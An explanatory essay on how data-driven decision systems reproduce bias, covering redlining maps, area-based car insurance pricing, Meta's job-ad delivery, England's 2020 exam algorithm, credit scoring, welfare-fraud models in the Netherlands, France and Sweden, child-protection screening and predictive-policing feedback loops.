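In the late 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US government agency, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities for mortgage risk. The grades ran from A, shown in green on the agency's maps, to D, shown in red, which gave redlining its name. The surveyors' forms had a space for the percentage of Black residents. Anyone who later judged a neighbourhood by its grade was therefore using race, even if they had never seen the forms.

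*The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) compares places within a quarter of a mile of each other on opposite sides of a line between two grades. Because the two sides often differed before the agency drew the line, the paper compares them with similar pairs of places that had no line between them. It also compares cities just above and just below 40,000 residents, the population above which the agency drew maps. Both comparisons suggest that a lower grade reduced home ownership and house values and increased segregation over the following decades.

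The maps mostly recorded a pattern that existed before them. *Race, Risk, and the Emergence of Federal Redlining* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2020) estimates that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-rated zones. Earlier discrimination and poverty had already pushed most of those households into run-down areas. The maps may still have done further harm later, but an old red line reflects several kinds of past treatment, not just the work of one agency.

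The pattern has lasted. Mitchell and Franco (2018), in a report for the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, found that about eighty years later, 74% of the areas once graded D had low to moderate incomes and about 64% had mostly minority residents. House values in such an area may help a lender predict how much it would lose if a borrower stopped paying. Adding race to the lender's model would not reduce the weight on house values to zero, so the feature would look legitimate on the test described above. Yet those values partly reflect decades in which people there found it harder to borrow.

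### Car insurance by neighbourhood

Motor insurers also price by area, and British data can show how much of the difference between areas follows the cost of claims. The charity Citizens Advice collected 649 online quotes in England for six invented customers at eight postcodes. Most details, including the car, the job and the absence of past claims, stayed the same, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying 'ethnicity penalty' for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. Quotes were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes where more than half of the residents were from ethnic minorities. Insurance Business reported that changing the customer's name made no significant difference, so insurers did not seem to be reacting to signs of an individual's ethnicity, but the address was enough to raise the price.

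Citizens Advice said that crime, deprivation, accidents and population density could not account for the difference, but it had no data on claims. In December 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, published an analysis that included claims data. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, used 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024. It matched each policy to the ethnic make-up of an area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents, then adjusted premiums for the insurer's expected claims cost, the customer's age, whether the area was urban, and details of the policy. The unexplained part below is the remaining difference compared with a hypothetical area where everyone is white.

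| Place | Residents from ethnic minorities | Average premium | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Without the adjustments, the difference for Luton was almost £300. Barakov and colleagues attribute most of it to risk, and suggest that running costs or risks missing from the data might explain the remaining £28.

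The adjustment's weak point is the expected claims cost, which comes from the insurers' own models. If those models overestimated risk in areas with many minority residents, the adjustment would hide the overcharge. The researchers therefore compared expected costs with what insurers actually paid out. The difference was roughly constant across most areas and slightly larger in the tenth of areas with the most minority residents. As a percentage of expected costs, it fell as the minority share of residents rose. This is fairly good evidence that claims cost more in areas with many minority residents, but it is incomplete because 53% of the figures for actual claims were missing or zero, and the researchers could not rerun their main analysis using those figures.

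The result also concerns areas, not individual people. Careful drivers in Luton, white or not, pay for their neighbours' accident and theft claims. The analysis was not designed to find out why claims are higher there.

Insurers elsewhere use cruder features. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), an audit of Italian car insurance, found that people born in Naples systematically get higher quotes. Birthplace has little obvious bearing on how someone drives, so it looks much more like a pure proxy than where they keep the car. Dutch insurers have charged more for flats with a letter in their number, such as 4A. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, use this example to show that a feature may reinforce social inequality even if the law does not list it as a protected characteristic.

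### Who sees a job advert

Insurers choose their rating factors, whereas an employer who advertises on Facebook may not know what decides who sees the advert. Each time there is space on a user's screen, adverts compete in an automated auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses:

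total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. If men have clicked more often than women on adverts for mechanic jobs, a new advert for a mechanic will tend to have a higher value in auctions to reach men and win more of them, even if the employer did not ask to target men.

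For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran several job adverts on Facebook with the same target audience, so differences in who saw them had to come from the platform or from competition for users' attention. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies an audience that was 75% Black. In another test, they made the pictures in adverts almost fully transparent, so that software could see them but people could not. The skew remained, which suggests that Facebook's software had classified the pictures before users could react to them.

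Regulators have since reached similar conclusions. The campaign group Global Witness placed real job adverts in several countries. *Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Kgomosotho, 2025) reports that in the Dutch test, men made up 96% of the audience for mechanic adverts and women made up 85–97% of the audience for secretary adverts. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender. The Institute accepted the tests as enough to presume discrimination, and Meta failed to rebut the presumption. According to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it. France's Defender of Rights also found indirect discrimination on 10 October 2025, a finding Meta rejected (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's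 ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

Meta's algorithm may have used data on sex directly. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* states that the company acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm. Kgomosotho instead treats the case as one of proxies, in which the algorithm avoided data on sex and relied on neutral substitutes. Outsiders can measure the skew, but they can't see which features cause it.

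In the United States, Meta settled a case about housing adverts in 2022 by agreeing to measure and reduce the skew in who sees them, under court oversight set to run until June 2026. Its system compares each group's share of an advert's views with its share of views of all adverts shown to the eligible audience over the past 30 days. If men and women each account for half of the views across all adverts, but one advert's views are 40% from men and 60% from women, the deviation is 10% and the system adjusts the bids. Of the adverts with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% had to stay within a 10% deviation by gender, and 81% by estimated race. The correction depends on data about gender and race, which a policy of unawareness would have ruled out.

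Imana and colleagues ran the same adverts with and without the correction. The correction reduced the skew, but the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement measures views, not the number of people reached, so a platform can comply by showing an advert repeatedly to the same few women, or by showing it to fewer men. When the researchers split an advert's budget instead, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost to the advertiser. Meta's design therefore caused the loss of reach, which equal treatment did not require.

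### England's exam grades in 2020

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, had no clicks or claims to work from when the pandemic cancelled the 2020 exams. It asked schools to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in every subject. Teachers' estimates were generous. At A level, the exams that decide university places, they would have raised the share of A and A* grades from 25% to about 38%. Ofqual therefore used the ranking but took the number of each grade mainly from the school's past results:

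share of a grade in 2020 = past share + *r* × (prediction for this year's pupils − prediction for past pupils)

The past share came from up to three years of the school's results in that subject. The predictions were based on how pupils had done in earlier exams, and *r* is the fraction of this year's pupils who had such results. If nobody at a school had got an A* in physics in those years, and the new pupils had the same earlier results as the old ones, the formula gives a share of zero, so the best pupil could not get an A* however good her work was.

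A school's past results partly reflect its teaching, and they predict the results of a whole year group quite well, but they also reflect which pupils go there. Ofqual reported in August 2020 that, compared with teachers' estimates, the grading process had lowered the share of grades at C or above by about 10 percentage points for the poorest pupils and about 8 for the richest. Part of that difference may have come from more generous estimates for poorer pupils, so it doesn't by itself prove that the formula was unfair to them.

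Past results are a poor guide to how a class of five will do, so Ofqual used teachers' estimates for very small classes and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15. Small classes are more common in private schools, where the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 in state comprehensives. The exception had a sound statistical basis and made no reference to wealth, but it mostly benefited pupils whose parents could pay for small classes.

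Ofqual also checked results by sex and ethnicity and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias, since the gaps between groups were similar to those of earlier years. This is weak reassurance, because the formula was designed to reproduce the results of earlier years. The formula also could not help a pupil whose school had improved or who was better than anyone the school had taught before. When the A-level results came out on 13 August, 39% of grades were below the teachers' estimates. Four days later, after protests, the government let pupils have the teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

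## Records that leave people out: credit, welfare fraud and child protection

Ofqual made its exception for small classes because a handful of past results is a poor basis for a prediction. Other institutions' records have similar gaps. A group may have few records, as older employees do at a young firm. A person's record may be nearly empty, like that of a loan applicant who has hardly ever borrowed (lenders call this a thin file). Or the outcome may be missing for everyone an earlier decision screened out. A bank, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Outcomes known only for selected people are called selective labels.

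### Groups with few records

The standard advice for the first gap is to collect more data about the missing group. Ceccon and colleagues tested how much the missing data matters, using the same public datasets as in their work on proxies. They removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept it in the test data. The table compares the results with those from an extreme version of their label bias test, in which they reversed all of the group's favourable labels instead of a fifth. Each figure is the percentage of people with the outcome whom the models correctly identified in the advantaged group, minus the same percentage in the disadvantaged group, in percentage points.

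| Data and groups compared | Original data | Group removed entirely | All its favourable labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Employment, white people and others | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Reoffending, white and Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, lighter and darker skin | 9 | 11 | 28 |

Removing four-fifths of the group never changed the gap by more than 3 points. A likely reason is that the same features predict the outcome in both groups, so a model can learn most of the relevant patterns from the majority. Label bias did far more harm, mostly where proxies were strong. In the income data, reversing a fifth of women's favourable labels did as much harm as leaving women out altogether.

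The researchers also combined the two problems. With a fifth of the favourable labels reversed, the gap was smaller in six of eight comparisons when the model was trained without any records of the disadvantaged group. Several of those differences were well within random variation, but the results are a reason to check the labels before adding more records of a group.

Ceccon and colleagues urge developers not to use this as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, carefully labelled records for testing, because nobody can measure a model's errors on people who are absent from the test data. Their experiment removed people at random, but in a real institution the few members of a group who appear in the files may be unusual, and the model's predictions for the whole group will then be based on them.

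They propose that developers publish a "data bias profile" of three numbers for each dataset: the difference in the groups' sizes, how well the other features predict the protected characteristic, and how much worse a model separates good outcomes from bad ones in the disadvantaged group. The last is meant to reveal label bias, though they concede that it may be impossible to tell biased labels from a real difference between the groups.

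### Thin credit files

In December 2020, 2.7% of American adults, about 7 million people, had no credit record. Another 9.8% had a record too sparse or too old for a widely used model to score. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025), published by the US consumer finance regulator, gives these figures. It also corrects the regulator's much-cited earlier estimate that 11% of adults had no record in 2010. The corrected figure is 5.8%, because the old data omitted people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of the people reclassified as having a record still had no score, so the correction makes little practical difference for them.

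Many people who have a credit score also have little credit history behind it. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied American mortgage applicants using the credit reports of 50 million people. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, which creates a selective labels problem, so they looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years. Over 90% of applicants had at least one such debt, and approved borrowers who had trouble with other debts were more likely to have trouble with their mortgage.

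A credit score should rank people who will pay above people who won't. By a standard measure of this ability, the score was 7% worse for minority applicants than for others, and 9% worse for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. (Blattner and Nelson estimated race from names and addresses, and income with a credit bureau's formula, so some people are probably in the wrong group.)

Noise of this kind can hurt a group even if its scores are right on average. A lender who knows that a score is unreliable will sensibly give it less weight:

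estimate = group average + *w* × (score − group average)

*w* = variance of true risk ÷ (variance of true risk + variance of noise)

Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores, which makes its variance 4.84 times as large. If true risk varies equally in both groups, and the noise in the majority's scores has the same variance as true risk, then *w* is 0.5 for the majority and 1 ÷ 5.84, or 0.17, for the minority. An applicant who scores 60 points better than her group's average is then treated as 30 points better than average if she belongs to the majority, but only about 10 points better if she belongs to the minority. This heavier discounting hurts reliable payers in the minority and helps unreliable ones. It also means that fewer minority applicants reach the lender's cut-off if it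 is above their group's average.

Better software would barely narrow the gap in accuracy between groups. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 219 items from credit reports, then tried using a separate model for each group and giving minority applicants more weight in training. Neither change helped much. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults, explained about half of the gap. The rest may arise because some lenders do not report to the credit bureaus, or because minority applicants more often lose income suddenly and in ways that are harder to predict.

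Using a model of lenders' decisions, they estimate that equally precise scores would cut the difference in approval rates by up to half. But people build credit files by borrowing, so someone who is refused credit will continue to have a thin file. In an article from Stanford GSB, Blattner suggests that lenders approve some people with fairly low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology firms already do. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses money and the borrower ends up with a worse record than before.

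### Outcomes that depend on who was checked

Fraud investigation records have larger gaps than lending records, because an office learns nothing about the people it never checks. Suppose a welfare office deals with 1,000 locals and 1,000 newcomers, and 4% of each group commit fraud. The office has investigated 50 locals and 300 newcomers, picked at random within each group, and caught 2 locals and 12 newcomers.

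If the office counts everyone it never investigated as honest, recorded fraud is 0.2% among locals and 1.2% among newcomers. A model trained on those records will rate newcomers as six times as risky, although the whole difference comes from the number of checks. If the office trains only on the people it investigated, the rates are 2 in 50 for locals and 12 in 300 for newcomers, which is 4% for both. This removes the false difference, provided the office picked people at random.

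Officials usually pick people who look suspicious, often for reasons they never write down, such as an evasive answer. Suppose each group of 1,000 includes 50 people who seem very suspicious, 15 of whom are cheating, and 250 who seem slightly suspicious, 15 of whom are also cheating. Another 10 cheats are among the remaining 700. The officials investigate locals only when they seem very suspicious, but they also investigate newcomers who seem slightly suspicious. They check 50 locals and catch 15, and check 300 newcomers and catch 30. The officials' impressions aren't in the model's data, so what it learns depends on how the office sets up the training.

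| What the model learns to predict | Locals | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether officials investigate, using everyone's records | 5% | 30% |
| Whether officials find fraud, counting the uninvestigated as honest | 1.5% | 3% |
| Whether officials find fraud, using only investigated people | 30% | 10% |

When trained only on people who were investigated, the model rates newcomers as one-third as risky as locals, although the two groups are equally honest. Officials were quicker to investigate newcomers, so the records include many harmless newcomers but leave out nearly all the harmless locals.

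Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal and prove that it holds generally under certain conditions. Among people whose recorded features are the same:

fraud rate among the investigated = true rate + average extra risk of the investigated

The extra risk is how much the unrecorded information raises a person's chance of fraud above the true rate. In the example it is 26 points for the investigated locals (4 + 26 = 30) and 6 points for the newcomers (4 + 6 = 10). When officials lower the threshold for investigating a group, they add people with less extra risk, so the average among those investigated falls. The model therefore gives a lower estimate of a group's risk when officials are more biased against that group. The theorem only compares estimates under more and less bias, so it does not guarantee that the model treats the group fairly.

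The same logic applies to favourable decisions. An employer who holds Black applicants to a higher standard hires only those with exceptional strengths, some of which are not recorded. These employees do well, so a model trained on employees' performance will overrate Black applicants. An employer who sets a lower standard to help a group may get a model that underrates it.

The result depends on several conditions. Officials must act on information that is missing from the data, and must interpret it about equally well for everyone, so that only the threshold they apply differs between groups. Random mistakes don't change the result, but stereotypes, or judgements that are less accurate for one group, might. The outcome must be recorded honestly, so the result doesn't hold if police plant evidence on Black suspects. The model's inputs must include race or other features from which it can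 be inferred. Otherwise, the effect can go in either direction. The developer must also train only on the selected cases, because with the other two set-ups in the table the model inherits the bias.

Rambachan and Roth tested this on New York's stop-and-frisk records, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They used only stops that led to a search, so they knew whether each person had been carrying anything illegal. They treated the officer's stated reason, such as a suspicious object, as the information missing from the data. They used half the searches to estimate how risky each person had looked, then deleted searches of lower-risk people from the other half, with a lower risk threshold for Black pedestrians than for white ones. By changing the thresholds, they raised the Black share of the remaining searches from 80% to 95%.

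As these artificial records became more biased, a model trained on the remaining searches placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskiest half. Models trained in the other two ways placed more of them there. The search results were real, but Rambachan and Roth had created the bias themselves, in exactly the form their theory requires. The test makes it credible that bias reversal still occurs in messy data with ordinary features, but it doesn't show whether the police's own bias took that form.

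### Loan applicants whom the bank rejected

Like the office that trains only on people it investigated, a bank that trains on repayment has no outcomes for the applicants it turned away. It can estimate how they would have behaved, which lenders call reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The bank had declined the applicants it thought most likely to default, and the paper concludes that the data cannot determine the correction that such methods try to make. If none of the 5,780 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants would be 1.7%. If all of them would have, it would be 61%. The repayment records are consistent with both figures and anything in between, so a narrower estimate has to rely on an assumption.

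The same paper cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases the model catches, collapses. A lender that checks only overall accuracy would therefore think the method was working.

*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of lending to small businesses in Malaysia, checked past rejections by scoring 264 rejected applicants with a model built on accepted ones. The model classed 256 as high risk, 8 as medium and none as low, and the paper infers that the rejections were "not arbitrary". The result suggests that the rejected firms' bank statements looked like those of borrowers who had struggled. But nobody lent to these firms, so the ratings remain untested. If the lender had wrongly refused every business of a certain type, the training data would have contained no examples that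 could reveal the mistake.

Missing outcomes also limit checks for discrimination. A bank can compare two groups' approval rates directly, but to compare error rates it also needs outcomes, which it lacks for the applicants it rejected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a measure based on accepted people misses any disparity among the rejected. It proposes predicting the missing outcomes, but this is only as reliable as the predictions. Researchers who study bail have the same problem, because nobody can observe what defendants kept in jail would have done if released.

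### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam

Rotterdam's model shows several of these gaps. Outsiders know an unusual amount about it because the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years obtaining the model, its code and, because of a mistake by the city, its training data. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients on 315 features, including age, sex, language, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year, and some investigators visited homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

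The training data covered only people the city had already investigated, and the label recorded whether investigators had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not. About half of these people had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of a random sample. The city had picked some people at random but investigated others after anonymous tips or in campaigns against particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. A model trained on this mixture learns partly who breaks the rules and partly how each kind of person came to be investigated.

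The dataset included only 52 people under 27, while a representative one of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age was the most important feature in the model, and younger people got higher scores. Lighthouse Reports blames the small number of examples, which makes accidental patterns more likely. Bias reversal is another possible cause. If caseworkers had investigated young people only on strong suspicion, the few in the data would have had an unusually high rate of breaches. Nobody outside the city knows how those 52 people were chosen.

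To see whom the model flagged, the journalists changed one detail at a time in every file, as Collier had done at St George's. When they changed every file to show poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when every file showed good Dutch. It was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men, and more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man. But the journalists did not have the fraud labels, so they couldn't check whether the people with higher scores had broken the rules more often.

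The model was also a weak predictor. By the city's own evaluation it was only 50% better than choosing people at random. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report from the city's court of audit, warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and that recipients had no way to see what part the algorithm played in their selection. Rotterdam's programmers had written a test for unequal results, but the city never ran it. It changed the features four times and then withdrew the model in 2021, saying that it could not remove the bias. It also accepted that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. (Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model and tested it in a pilot.)

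### Childcare benefits, and the French and Swedish systems

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model that the Dutch tax authorities adopted in 2013 to find childcare-benefit applications likely to contain errors. One of its features was citizenship itself, rather than a proxy for it, and applicants who were not Dutch citizens got higher risk scores. The model was self-learning, meaning it adjusted its own rules over time. The officials who handled a flagged case could not see what had produced the score, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

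When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. They treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature, as fraud and demanded large repayments in a lump sum. They had to show that fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself, which gave them a reason to seize funds whether or not the accusation was right. They falsely accused tens of thousands of people, some of whom lost their homes, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

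How much of this the model caused is uncertain. Amnesty International calls it a small but important part of the scandal, and the harsh rules would have ruined families even if officials had picked them by hand. The discrimination is better established. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports that official investigations found foreign nationality among the risk factors, and that the authorities also illegally recorded whether Dutch citizens held a second nationality. In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the authorities had breached the right to non-discrimination by using an algorithm unlawfully, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

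In 2020, a court stopped another of the Dutch state's fraud-detection systems, SyRI. The government kept SyRI's risk model secret, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025). In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores households for the risk that it has overpaid them. A low income, unemployment and an address in a poor area all raise the score. The agency confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. In October 2024 fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

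Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to select claims for the benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. In 2024 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and its partners reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree. The agency stopped using the model in 2025, after the Swedish data protection authority began looking into it.

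### Child protection in Allegheny County

Having few records on file counts against a loan applicant but can protect a parent from a child neglect investigation. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone reports possible child neglect, the tool gives the call screener a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the estimated chance that the child will be removed from home within two years, and the screener uses it to help decide whether the county should investigate.

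The tool relies on the county's own records, such as earlier reports about the family, time in jail and publicly funded treatment for addiction or mental illness. A parent's sessions with a private therapist don't appear in these records, while a poorer parent with the same illness may have years of entries. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks called the result "poverty profiling". The tool is trained to predict whether a child will be removed from home, which is a decision made by officials and judges. If they watch poor families more closely, the removal data will partly reflect that attention, even though the county can reply that past contact with public services does help to predict removal.

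*The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) concerns a different model, which predicts whether children can successfully return to their families. It lists two related pitfalls. One is selective labels. The other is that the amount of data about a family can itself become a predictor, so a long file may raise a score whatever it contains.

Allegheny's screeners can disagree with the score. In a 2022 study of the tool, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward for investigation. With the screeners' judgement included, the gap was 9 points.

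## Predictions that shape the next round of data: policing and visas

In Allegheny County, a high score can lead to an investigation, which adds another entry to the family's file. If the county later trains a new model on those files, this creates a feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's predictions influence later training data. Researchers have studied this most closely in policing. Software predicts where crime will happen, officers go there, and the offences they find become data for the next prediction.

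Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 51 offences in the first and 49 in the second. Every day they patrol the area with more recorded offences and find ten more there. Nobody patrols the other area, so its count stays the same. After 30 days the police have recorded 351 offences in the first area and 49 in the second, and the first area's share of recorded crime has risen from 51% to 88%.

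All 351 offences happened, so an auditor who checked the files for errors would find none. The forecast also looks accurate, because it points to the first area each day and that day's new records come from there. The files lack only the offences that officers would have found in the second area. This is the problem of selective labels again, except that the model's predictions now determine which offences officers record.

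If the police instead divide their patrols in proportion to the records, the first area gets 51% of the patrols and about 51% of the newly recorded offences. After 30 days the counts are roughly 204 and 196. The gap in shares stays the same, even though the two areas are identical.

### Drawing patrols from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used an urn model to work out the long-term effect of this proportional version. The urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day someone draws a ball at random, and an officer goes to the area of that colour. She then returns the ball and, if she found an offence, adds another of the same colour.

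When crime is equal in both areas, the mix of colours eventually settles at a random level, whose probabilities depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. Continuing the patrols therefore does not show that the areas are the same. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 51 red balls and 49 of the other colour, the red share usually ends within ten percentage points of 51%.

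In an urn model of predictive policing, each recorded offence makes future patrols in the same area more likely. If crime rates differ even slightly, the area with more crime eventually receives nearly every patrol. Suppose officers find an offence on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. B's share of patrols approaches 100% over time, though it has only 52% of the crime, because its recorded offences grow at a slightly higher rate and the difference compounds.

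The split can take a very long time to develop, however. With rates this close and equal numbers of balls at the start, A's stock would on average have to multiply more than three billion times before B held nine-tenths of the balls. The split widens much sooner if the rates are further apart or if the software discards old records. PredPol, a widely used commercial system, discards them by training only on a limited window of recent crimes. Ensign and colleagues simulated this for two areas of Oakland, California, by removing 1% of the balls each day. The areas had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug offences a day, so the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share climbed towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

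One correction offsets the extra offences that officers find in an area because the model sends them there more often. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the police discard 90% of the offences they discover in A and 10% of those in B. Suppose they make 100 patrols and find one offence on each. They keep 9 of the 90 offences from A and 9 of the 10 from B, which correctly shows that the two areas have equal crime. Survey statisticians make a similar adjustment when they have sampled some households more heavily than others.

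A police force can do this without access to the vendor's code, because only the input data change. In simulations with PredPol's published algorithm, the corrected forecasts were noisy but stayed around the correct split. The method needs some patrols everywhere, because an area that nobody visits, like the second area in the opening example, produces no data to reweight. It also assumes that officers discover offences at the true rate wherever they go, but they may well search harder in some places than in others.

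### Oakland's drug records

PredPol's algorithm borrows from the study of earthquakes. Each square on the map has a background rate of crime, and every recorded crime adds a temporary boost, much as a tremor raises the chance of aftershocks:

predicted rate = background rate + fading boosts from past recorded crimes

The company's founders called the algorithm race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what it would do with drug offences recorded by the Oakland police. They chose drugs because a national health survey provided a second source of data on drug use. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's make-up, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland.

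Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard as elsewhere. Most residents of those neighbourhoods were poor and not white. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same for all three groups.

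Up to this point, the algorithm's predictions had not affected its training data, and it had only repeated a pattern already in the records. *To predict and serve?* then simulates a feedback loop by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and including the extra crimes in later training data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

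Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), answers that the company's lobbyist had told the San Francisco police that it did when selling to them. Others pointed out that people do not always take drugs where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the human rights research group where Lum and Isaac worked, replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession. This only partly answers the objection, since someone who takes drugs at home may still be caught carrying them across town.

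The second part of the study depends on the 20% increase that Lum and Isaac assumed, but not on where people take drugs. No officer ever followed these maps, so the simulation shows what the algorithm does with lopsided records, but not how many extra offences real patrols would add to them.

### A field trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses data from real patrols. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map of twenty boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. On randomly chosen days, the same kind of algorithm that Lum and Isaac tested chose the boxes. On the other days a crime analyst chose them, and the officers did not know which method had been used. The table shows the number of arrests inside the boxes, with North Hollywood's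 figures adjusted for an unequal number of days.

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Black people among them | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Black people among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 2 | 61 | 9 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 9 | 57 | 15 |
| Southwest | 102 | 71 | 208 | 158 |

Arrests almost doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also contained two to three times as many reported crimes. Arrests per crime fell in Foothill and did not change significantly in the other two divisions. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly, either inside the boxes or across the divisions as a whole.

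That is weaker than finding no difference. Across the three divisions, the Black share of arrests in the boxes was 49% on the analysts' days and 56% on the algorithm's. With so few arrests, chance could produce this gap, but the trial cannot rule out a real increase. Isaac reanalysed the figures, stressed that Black arrests in the Southwest boxes had risen by 122%, and reported a significant racial difference. But he ran the test on arrests per 100,000 residents instead of the counts. In a division with few Black residents, that treats a handful of arrests as if there were many, so his result doesn't settle whether the increase was real.

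The trial was also ill-suited to detecting a feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, so each could use any extra records the other produced. The algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, whereas police find drug offences largely by looking for them. The analysts' maps may already have been skewed, and Brantingham and colleagues accept that they could not tell whether the arrests themselves were biased.

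Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol and were directors of it, as the article discloses. Even so, they write that "pessimism may be warranted" if software learns from arrests or from offences that officers can choose not to pursue. Lum and Isaac had tested that kind of data, so both studies may be right.

### Crimes that victims report

Victims and witnesses make around 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene only about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). A burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, which weakens the feedback loop. In the urn model, with crime rates of 10% in one area and 20% in another, the lower-crime area ends up with no patrols if the police learn only from what officers discover. If they give residents' reports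 equal weight, that area gets 27% of patrols, which is still less than its 33% share of the crime.

This calculation assumes that people report crime equally readily everywhere. Isaac cites a long-running US survey in which victims told the police about only 40% of nonlethal violent crimes and 32% of property crimes, and victims who were not white reported less often. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated the effect of unequal reporting with survey data from Bogotá. Predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting towards districts where people reported more. Residents of the low-reporting districts would get too little protection, which is a different harm from the heavy policing in the Oakland simulation.

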